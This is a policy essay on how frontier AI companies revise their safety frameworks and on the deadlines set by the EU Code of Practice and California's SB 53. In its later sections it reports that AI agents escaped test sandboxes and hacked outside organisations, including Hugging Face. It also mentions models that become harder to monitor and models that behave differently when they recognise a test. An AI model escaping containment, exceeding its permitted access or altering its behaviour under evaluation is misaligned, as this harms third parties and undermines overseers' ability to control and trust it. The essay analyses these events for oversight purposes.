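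Google DeepMind lists the versions of its safety framework on its site, and Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain the third. The revisions have mostly added risks or safeguards. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version an improvement, but criticises its thin governance section and its reliance on the company's own judgement.

OpenAI's 2025 revision was more contentious. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI might now release a riskier model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it found the framework a weak commitment, because the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

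OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its voluntary safety plan because the category did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, disagreed, noting that the first version's highest threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. OpenAI itself later addressed harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 that explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU.

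OpenAI appears not to have revised the Preparedness Framework since version 2, which is now almost 20 months old. In May 2026, the company said the framework remained the foundation of its approach. With so few revisions, OpenAI cannot have changed its limits often, but a plan written for o3 may not suit GPT-6.2.

### What prompts a fresh evaluation

A framework also needs to define what change triggers model testing. Early frameworks used growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a company doubles its computing power and makes its algorithms twice as efficient, effective compute grows fourfold.

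The time it takes to reach such a trigger depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's policy gives an illustrative baseline of ninefold growth a year, which would become 81-fold a year if progress were twice as fast.

| Increase that requires new tests | Framework | Time at 9-fold growth a year | Time at 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | OpenAI, 2023 | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
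| 4-fold | Anthropic, until 2026 | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6-fold | Google DeepMind, 2024 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

A compute trigger, unlike a fixed six-month interval, makes tests more frequent as progress speeds up. But compute is a poor measure of improvements made after the main training, such as giving a model better tools. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore added time limits, both initially three months.

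Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the fixed multiples with judgements about capability and risk. OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards do not address. Google DeepMind says it checks for dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life, but does not specify how often in its online summary.

Anthropic combines an interval with two triggers. It publishes a Risk Report, covering all its public models and some internal ones, every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when:

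- it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public
- it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case it has 30 days

A Risk Report can describe the situation as it stood 30 days before publication, so its information may be seven months old when the next one appears. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons would grow almost fourfold in those seven months. The triggers should catch most of that growth, but the company decides what counts as "significantly" more capable, much as a chemical operator decides whether a modification is significant. The company also has to test a model before it can judge whether the model meets that standard.

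Reviews at fixed intervals can therefore catch problems that no trigger would. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. During those months its plan was out of date, although nobody had changed the text.

### Tests that models outgrew

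A test can show that a model is below a threshold only while the model does badly on it. Suppose a company sets 20 short research tasks and treats a score below 10 as evidence that a model cannot replace a junior researcher. A model that scores 6 is probably below the threshold, but one that scores 19 might be above it, or might be good at short tasks and very bad at a six-month project. Researchers call the test saturated at that point, because if the next model scores 20, the company learns almost nothing about how much has changed.

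In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that crossing it was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. By August, its best task-based tests for this capability had saturated.

Anthropic now relies more on the pace of progress. Under its current policy, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, the automation of research plausibly explains much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely.

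"Doubling" here means making two years' normal progress in one. With a baseline of ninefold growth a year, progress at *s* times the normal speed gives growth of 9^s:

| Speed of progress | Growth in effective compute in a year |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9-fold |
| 1.5 times normal | 27-fold |
| 1.97 times normal | 76-fold |
| Double | 81-fold |

Version 3.4 excluded cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown from this definition. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the speed of progress but AI tools doubled it again, progress would continue at its normal speed and the threshold would not be met. Anthropic argued that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress need not lead to that.

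The timing looks suspicious because the new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the date as of which the next Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models. Anthropic concluded that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which saw a private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

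The new wording probably did not settle the dispute, because it excludes only steady progress, and the dispute was about how much progress had accelerated. Soon afterward, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

The definition is still hard to apply. Cotra, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), read the policy alongside METR's wider investigation and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The difference between a factor of 1.97 and a factor of two is far too small for anyone to measure. METR's estimate of the overall speed-up had an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to three.

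### Sorting the revisions

| Kind of revision | Examples |
|---|---|
| A model reached a threshold before the company had defined the safeguards | No clear case |
| A test stopped telling models apart | Anthropic 3.1 and 3.4, indirectly |
| The company loosened a commitment | Anthropic 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 3.0; OpenAI version 2 |
| The company added risks, safeguards or outside checks | Anthropic 2.1, 3.0 and 3.2; Google DeepMind 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1 |

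The table leaves out Anthropic 3.3 because it is unclear from the change log whether the new weapons threshold is easier or harder to reach.

The first row is empty partly because companies changed their rules before models reached the limits. Anthropic originally promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In March 2025, seven weeks before it launched its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, it replaced that promise with one to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

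OpenAI came close to filling that row in August 2026, when it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a forthcoming model. Anthropic also came close with its November announcement. Its policy already listed what it would do at the AI research threshold, including logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for problems. But Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

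### The change eight days before Claude Opus 4

The May 2025 revision, version 2.2, reduced the protection that the ASL-3 security standard required against insiders stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a foreign state from this requirement. Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders, and to sophisticated insiders acting for themselves or anyone else.

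Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the biological weapons threshold, but could not rule it out.

Anthropic described the revision as minor. It argued that the main biological danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights, which few employees would be capable of. For automated AI research, it argued, the main danger was sabotage by the model itself, which does not require theft. On this account, Anthropic read the standard closely when it was about to apply it, and removed a requirement that did little against the threats it was meant to address.

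The less charitable reading is that Anthropic lowered its own standard because it could not meet it in time. None of its published reasons depended on anything new in May 2025, so it could have made the same argument months earlier. The argument also has a gap, because a single employee who leaked the weights could give many people a model without safeguards.

The change log does not show whether Anthropic's security on 22 May would have met the standard as it stood on 13 May. If it would not have, Anthropic changed the standard in order to meet it, even if it had good reasons; otherwise, the revision made no difference to the launch.

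### Telling upkeep from moving the limit

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. Requiring a draft 60 days ahead would help by making it harder for the company to adjust a limit in response to last-minute test results. An exception could let it tighten a safeguard immediately.

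Published reasons are more convincing when they rest on new evidence, such as a failed test or an unexpected attack. Outsiders also need to see exactly what changed. Anthropic's updates page has marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, the two most extensive rewrites.

Outside review has already had some effect. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and METR expected at the time that Anthropic would amend the public version. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has also begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to that of employees. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's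 November review, and METR was assessing the company's account of its risks, not approving changes to the policy.

The most direct evidence of whether a revision made a release possible would come from checking the new model against both the old and the new wording, whenever the revision came within, say, three months of the release. The FDA similarly advises testing a new version of a device against both the original and its immediate predecessor. If the model passes under both wordings, the release did not depend on the revision. If it passes only under the new one, the company would have to disclose that and defend the change publicly. In May 2025, this would have required Anthropic to say whether its security for Claude Opus 4 protected the weights from its own employees.

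## The EU Code of Practice: yearly assessments, six-monthly reports and change triggers

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI decide for themselves when to rewrite their frameworks, but all three have also agreed to an EU timetable for keeping them current. The timetable is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The rules below come from the chapter's text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

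### Legal standing

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act binds developers of the most advanced models whether or not they sign. It requires them to evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (roughly, those that could cause large-scale harm), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies can follow the Code to show that they meet these requirements, and those that don't sign must show it another way.

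CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. But the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could therefore still act against a company that had met every deadline.

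The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to fix problems or withdraw a model, and impose fines (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026). The fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

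Under the Code, the company itself must decide that a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, and must then send the AI Office its reasons. The Commission does not approve models beforehand.

### The timetable

The deadlines cover both the company's framework and its report on each model.

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Confirm the framework | At least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the Act's systemic-risk rules cover the model |
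| Send the AI Office the framework, or an update to it | Within five business days of confirming it |
| Assess whether the framework is still adequate | Every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if a change trigger applies |
| Send the AI Office the model report | By the day of release |
| Send a delayed model report | Up to 15 business days late, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and gets an interim report without delay |
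| Update the report on one of the company's most capable models | At least every six months, or sooner if a change trigger applies |
| Send the AI Office an updated model report | Within five business days of confirming the update |

A company "confirms" a document by getting the approvals its own rules require, so the five-day limit starts only after that sign-off. The limits before sign-off are looser, requiring a company to update its framework "without undue delay" after an assessment, and a model report within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of a problem.

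In the framework assessment, the company must consider whether its framework suits its models as they are now and as it expects them to be over the next 12 months. It must also list any times it did not follow the framework, explain why, and plan a remedy if it might happen again. This list could expose a safety process that, as at Buncefield, nobody uses, although the company is reporting on itself.

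An earlier draft would have required these assessments every six months. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected that this would divert safety researchers into "producing redundant documentation". The final text requires them every 12 months. A yearly interval makes more sense for a document about processes than for one about a particular model, though a company might well review its framework twice a year anyway, given how often Anthropic has revised its policy.

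### What triggers an early update

Measure 1.3 of the Code lists examples of reasons to reassess a framework early, and Measure 7.6 does the same for model reports. The cases in the right-hand column are invented.

| Document | Reason for an early review | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The company changes how it develops models, and this could make a risk unacceptable | AI agents start designing training runs with little supervision |
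| Framework | A serious incident or near miss involves its models or similar ones | A competitor's model escapes from a test |
| Framework | Safeguards weaken, or a model's abilities or tendencies change materially | Users share a way round a filter |
| Model report | A condition that the company itself listed in the report comes true | The filter now misses 5 per cent of dangerous requests, when the company had assumed 1 per cent |
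| Model report | The model's abilities, tendencies or access change materially | The model can now make payments |
| Model report | People start using the model in a materially different way | A power company connects it to a control room |
| Model report | A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one | A similar model helps someone attack a hospital |
| Model report | New evidence undermines the tests, or better tests appear | Researchers find that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test |

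These triggers depend on what a model can do, so a company cannot avoid them by calling a large improvement a minor version. They also cover changes that involve no new model, such as an increase in inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. If a company lets a model work on a problem for ten hours instead of one, the same model may complete tasks it failed in testing.

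The fourth row works a little like the FDA's advance plans for medical devices. In each model report, the company must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold, and it must update the report if one of them occurs. How much this helps depends on how specific the conditions are. The AI Office can check a condition such as "if more than 2 per cent of attacks get past the filter", but not one as vague as "if risks increase significantly".

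The company judges first whether a trigger applies. It needs to update a model report only if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its case. It would have no such grounds for an ability it had never looked for, so the triggers depend on the duty to keep looking. The Code of Practice requires quick tests throughout a model's life, at points the company sets by time, computing power or stage of development. After release, the company must also monitor how the model behaves in use and give outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

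The rule for deliberate changes is stricter. If the company plans a change that would require an updated report, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment before it releases the change. A full assessment means identifying the risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Seveso requires notice before a modification, but the Code requires only that the work be complete by then. The company then has five business days to send the AI Office the updated report, so the change may already be in use when the office learns of it.

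### Forecasts in the plan

In its framework, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, and state its assumptions and uncertainties. A tier is much like a capability threshold. For each of the main risks, the company must define at least one tier that its model has not reached.

For instance, a company might estimate a 50 per cent chance of reaching its next hacking tier by September 2027 and an 80 per cent chance by March 2028. The AI Office could then ask whether the safeguards for that tier would be ready by September 2027. It could also compare the company's past estimates with what happened. If the company had given a tier a 10 per cent chance of arriving within a year and reached it in four months, that could be bad luck, but if this happened with three tiers in a row, the AI Office should trust the forecasts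 much less. Companies do not promise that their estimates will prove right, and the Code treats information about future developments as subject to change.

METR (2025) published an example framework, free for anyone to reuse, with a section for these estimates.

The model report must include a shorter outlook, describing in general terms how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. It must also cover how future models may differ in abilities and tendencies, and any new safeguards planned for them. This outlook should give the AI Office some warning of the next model but, unlike an FDA plan, does not give the company permission to make the changes it describes.

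Forecasts like these help with abilities that people already measure, such as hacking, but a company cannot estimate when a danger it has not thought of will appear.

### Risks that are not on the list

The Code names four risks that every company must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model
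- large and sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or of people who make important decisions

The company must also search for other risks. It starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then draws up a list, using past incidents, near misses, what it has seen of its models in use, and any relevant information from the AI Office. Finally, it considers what could cause each risk and how the harm could spread, and decides which risks are systemic.

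Suppose a company's testers find that copies of a shopping assistant, each acting for a different seller, have started working together to keep prices high. None of the four named risks clearly covers this, but the Code's examples of risks include harm to economic security, and its possible causes include collusion between models. If millions of sellers might use the assistant, the company would have good reason to treat this as a systemic risk, describe how it could happen and set a limit on how much risk to accept.

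The testers could notice such behaviour because the Code requires some open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours" as well as known dangers. The Code is stricter on this point than France's rules for chemical sites. However, it also lets a company reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate", so a company in a hurry could copy last year's list of risks and declare it appropriate.

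Another weakness is that the Code does not explicitly require the model report to list the risks the company considered and rejected, although the report must describe how the company searched for risks and which ones it found. A reviewer who sees only the accepted risks would have trouble spotting one that the company had wrongly ruled out, as happened at Buncefield. Adding a list of rejected risks, with a sentence or two of explanation for each, would take little work.

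### Exemptions

A company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access have not changed since the last report. It can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, because the new model's report would soon follow.

A further exemption covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have completed a full assessment whose report the AI Office has received. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

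- the company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could occur
- the model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick tests, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk
- no known difference in its design, abilities, access or safeguards would materially raise the risk

This is close to the combination of baselines suggested earlier for a nuclear-style change test. A model that passes the test for every risk is exempt from the six-monthly update, outside evaluation and publishing a summary of its report. A cheap, fast version of an existing model could well qualify, which would leave reviewers more time for the leading models.

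The exemption for similarly safe models could also let small changes add up. Suppose model B scores slightly higher than model A and qualifies as similarly safe. If B can then serve as the reference for C, and C for D, D may score well above A even though each step was small. The Code requires a reference model to have completed the full assessment, but does not make clear whether a model that skipped parts of it under the exemption counts. US law avoids this problem for medical devices by requiring each new version to be compared with the one the FDA originally cleared.

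Reference models from before July 2025 may never have had a full assessment. This is less of a concern because a new model that scores no higher than one of them would be far behind the current leaders.

### A calendar for two models

Suppose a company releases its first model under the Code, model A, on 25 January 2027. In March it lets A make payments and spend longer on hard problems. On 24 May it releases a more capable successor, model B. The dates don't account for public holidays.

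| Date | What happens | What the AI Office has received |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Last day to confirm the framework | Perhaps nothing |
| 18 January | Last day to send the framework, if confirmed on the 11th | Framework |
| 25 January | Model A goes on the market | Report on A, or an interim report |
| 15 February | Last day for a delayed report | Full report on A |
| 15 March | The company confirms its updated report and releases the changes to A | Perhaps nothing new |
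| 22 March | Last day to send the updated report | Updated report on A |
| 24 May | Model B goes on the market | Report on B, or an interim report |
| 14 June | Last day for a delayed report | Full report on B |
| 22 September | Next update on A, if it is still among the company's most capable models and no exemption applies | Perhaps nothing new |
| 24 November | Six-monthly update on B, if B's report arrived on release day and no exemption applies | Updated report on B |
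| 25 January 2028 | Last day for the first yearly framework assessment | Any update that results, within five business days of confirmation |

The calendar shows that the six-month interval prompts few updates from a company that releases models often. By September, model A is probably no longer among the company's most capable models, so no scheduled update is due even if millions of people still use it. At the 77-day median gap in METR's log, a company would release two successors before any model was six months old. After that, only the change triggers would require the company to update the older model's report.

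At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon of leading models would slightly more than double between January and May. If the company saw signs of such a jump while training B, it would have reason to reassess its framework before releasing B instead of waiting until January 2028.

The one-month exemption could leave a report out of date if a release is delayed, and Anthropic's pause in November showed that delays do happen. Suppose the company had postponed B until 20 October and had made small improvements to A since March, too minor to require an early update. A's scheduled update would still be due on 22 September, but the company could skip it because B was less than a month away. If B were then delayed until mid-December, A's report would be almost nine months old. The Code sets no new date for this case, though the sensible reading is that the exemption lapses once the month has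 passed.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

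A more pointed round of requests followed in the autumn, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relied on Euronews reporting. The companies had to list every case in which a model had escaped containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June, contributed some of the questions.

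According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Companies that follow the Code should already have covered much of this in their model reports. A serious incident is a reason to update a model report, and the update needs a log of what changed and why. One of the Code's examples of what a report should mention is a model whose written reasoning has become harder to read. The Commission may have asked because the reports were thin, or just because it wanted more detail. Outsiders cannot tell, because the reports are mostly confidential.

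On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then more than four months had passed since the first incidents became public, and Anthropic had launched Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

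It is also unclear whether the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this puts internal testing outside its scope. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Code applies to a model's whole life, including development before release. But the Commission enforces the Act, and a broad reading of the research exemption would leave the Code's commitments on development before release close to voluntary.

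### Too few reviewers?

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

A rough calculation with invented figures suggests that the unit's 36 people could probably read every report with some care, but could not investigate each model in depth while also pursuing incidents. Suppose eight companies each send five new or updated model reports a year, and each report takes four people 20 business days to review. The reviews would then take 3,200 days of work a year, or about 15 full-time staff. If each review took 60 business days, they would require about 45 staff, more than the whole unit.

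More staff would not solve the problem if they could only read what companies send. In a letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check these claims itself, including test results and how much computing power a company has used. The Commission already has the legal power to evaluate models, but it mainly lacks the people and equipment to do so.

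### Can anyone review a release-day report in time?

If a report arrives on release day, the AI Office cannot review it before release. The Code also sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, which gives an indication of how long careful work takes. If the AI Office took 20 business days to review model A's report, it would finish on 22 February, four weeks after release. If the report arrived 15 business days late, the review would finish on 15 March, seven weeks after release.

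In the meantime, the AI Office would have only the interim report, which must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and whether the model changes the wider picture of AI risk. The report doesn't have to include the full test results, so reviewers would have the company's argument but little of the evidence for it.

With 77 days between models, a seven-week review would end four weeks before the next release. That is soon enough to affect the next model, and much faster than the four months Britain's HSE allows itself for a revised chemical safety report. The review could also help with the model already on sale, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or withdraw the model within hours if the Commission orders it to. This makes late review less dangerous for AI than for a chemical tank, which is harder to remove once it is in the ground,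 but changes made after the review would not help people harmed in the first seven weeks.

The AI Office could also start earlier, using information it already receives. The January report on A should describe how the next model may differ, and the framework should include an estimate of when the company will reach its next tier. If both indicated a large jump in hacking ability by summer, reviewers could choose tests in April and ask for early access to B, instead of treating every release alike.

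Sending a draft report 20 business days before release would go further. It would delay some launches, and the company might still be changing the model while reviewers read about it. Those drawbacks seem too great to accept for every release, but reasonable when a model is likely to reach a new tier. The case is strongest for a model whose weights the company plans to publish. Once people have downloaded the weights, the Commission cannot recall them, so a review that starts on release day comes too late to prevent or undo the release.

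## California's SB 53: yearly review and publication after the change

Companies' reports under the EU Code go to the AI Office and mostly stay confidential. California relies much more on the public. Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest AI developers to post a safety plan on their websites and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

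The law covers "frontier developers", those that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It deals with catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

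### Two public documents and a confidential summary

The review and change rules below come from Public.Law's copy of the statute, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must publish a framework that applies to all its frontier models and describes its approach to ten topics, including how it sets capability thresholds, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law lets each company decide what its approach will be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures.

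The second document is the transparency report, California's version of a model report. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of the model's catastrophic risks, the results, the role of outside evaluators and anything else it did to follow its framework. The developer can include this summary in a system card.

| What the company provides | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Review at least once a year, and update "as appropriate" | The public |
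| Materially modified framework, with a justification | Within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | Before or at the deployment of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

No official approves the framework or the release. A company can post its transparency report and launch the model in the same minute.

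Under SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to someone outside the company. A model that only the developer's own staff and agents use therefore needs no transparency report, however capable it is, which is why the quarterly summaries matter. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their assessments of these internal models, but late amendments replaced this with confidential summaries. The company must summarise "any assessment" it has made, but this rule does not require it to make a new one each quarter.

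The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, a limit that legislators cut from $10 million. The EU's maximum is 3 per cent of yearly sales, which would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales.

### What starts the 30-day clock

Under SB 53, the 30-day rule applies only when a company makes a material change to its framework. If its models become far more capable but it leaves the framework unchanged, the rule doesn't apply. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) summarises the rule as a duty to update the framework within 30 days of any material change, which a reader could take to include a big jump in a model's abilities.

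The rule also lets a developer publish a change after making it, whereas Seveso requires an operator to send in its updates before making a significant modification. If a Californian developer relaxes its framework on 1 March and releases a new model under it on 10 March, it has until 31 March to publish the new framework and its reasons. For three weeks, people could be using the model while the company's website still showed the stricter version. Anthropic's own policy is tighter than the law on this point, because it requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

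The yearly review is the only fixed deadline for a framework that has not changed. The company does not have to announce that it has done the review, so an old date on a framework could mean either that the company checked it and found it sound or that it did not check. British chemical operators have to write to the regulator when a review leads to no changes. A framework published on 1 January 2026 is due for its first review around the end of that year, so this part of the law is still almost untested.

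### What counts as "material" or "substantially modified"

The section does not define a material modification. Raising a capability threshold would surely be one, and correcting a spelling mistake would not. But if a company has committed in its framework to outside testing of "every new model" and then inserts "significantly" before "new", whether the change is material depends on how many models would no longer get outside testing. The company may not know that when it makes the edit.

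For models, the law hands the question to the developer. The framework must describe how the company decides that it has modified a model enough to need a new transparency report. Two companies could write quite different rules, as in this invented comparison:

| Change to a model already on sale | Company A reports after new training | Company B reports after higher scores on danger tests |
|---|---|---|
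| Retraining makes its tone calmer | Report | No report |
| It may work for ten hours on a problem instead of one | No report | Report, if the company reruns the tests and scores rise |
| It can now make payments | No report | No report |
| The company weakens a filter against biological misuse | No report | Depends on whether the tests include the filter |

Both companies would have described a method, as the law requires, though a court might still find a particular change plainly substantial. Neither method covers the payments, whereas under the EU Code a material change in a model's access is a reason to update its report.

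The framework must also describe any criteria that trigger updates to it, so a company could commit to more than the yearly minimum. For instance, it could promise to reassess its safeguards within two weeks whenever a model's hacking score doubles. Because the law requires companies to comply with their own frameworks, missing that deadline would be a violation. If the company promised only to reassess "when appropriate", a violation would be much harder to prove, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

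### The first year

To comply with SB 53, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The company kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that can go further than the law or differ from it. OpenAI likewise keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework.

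The separation affects which promises the state can enforce. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and argued that it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic openly loosened its own commitment to pause development, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and gave reasons. But if SB 53 applies only to the compliance framework, as Anthropic intends, the law required the company to publish the change and its reasons only if the same commitment also appeared in that framework.

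Keeping two documents has some merit, because companies would probably publish fewer ambitions if every one became legally binding. But readers have to compare the documents to find out which promises bind the company. The law does apply to the voluntary policy in one way. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever they make them, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

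The first public allegation of a violation came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI denied it. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to pick its own plan, which it can change as needed, and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, which left open whether it would investigate.

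A bigger test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that these are essentially cases of death, injury or catastrophic harm. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the break-in did not qualify. The exclusion was partly the legislature's choice, since late amendments had limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

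Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued the company on 16 November. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of other incidents.

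The heading of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and would apply without it. Yet some of the conduct alleged in the case, California's most important against a frontier developer, resembles what SB 53 was meant to catch. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests. SB 53 might still play a part in the case, because unfair competition law can also cover breaches of other statutes.

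### Trusting and verifying

Supporters describe SB 53 as "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and then checks their claims.

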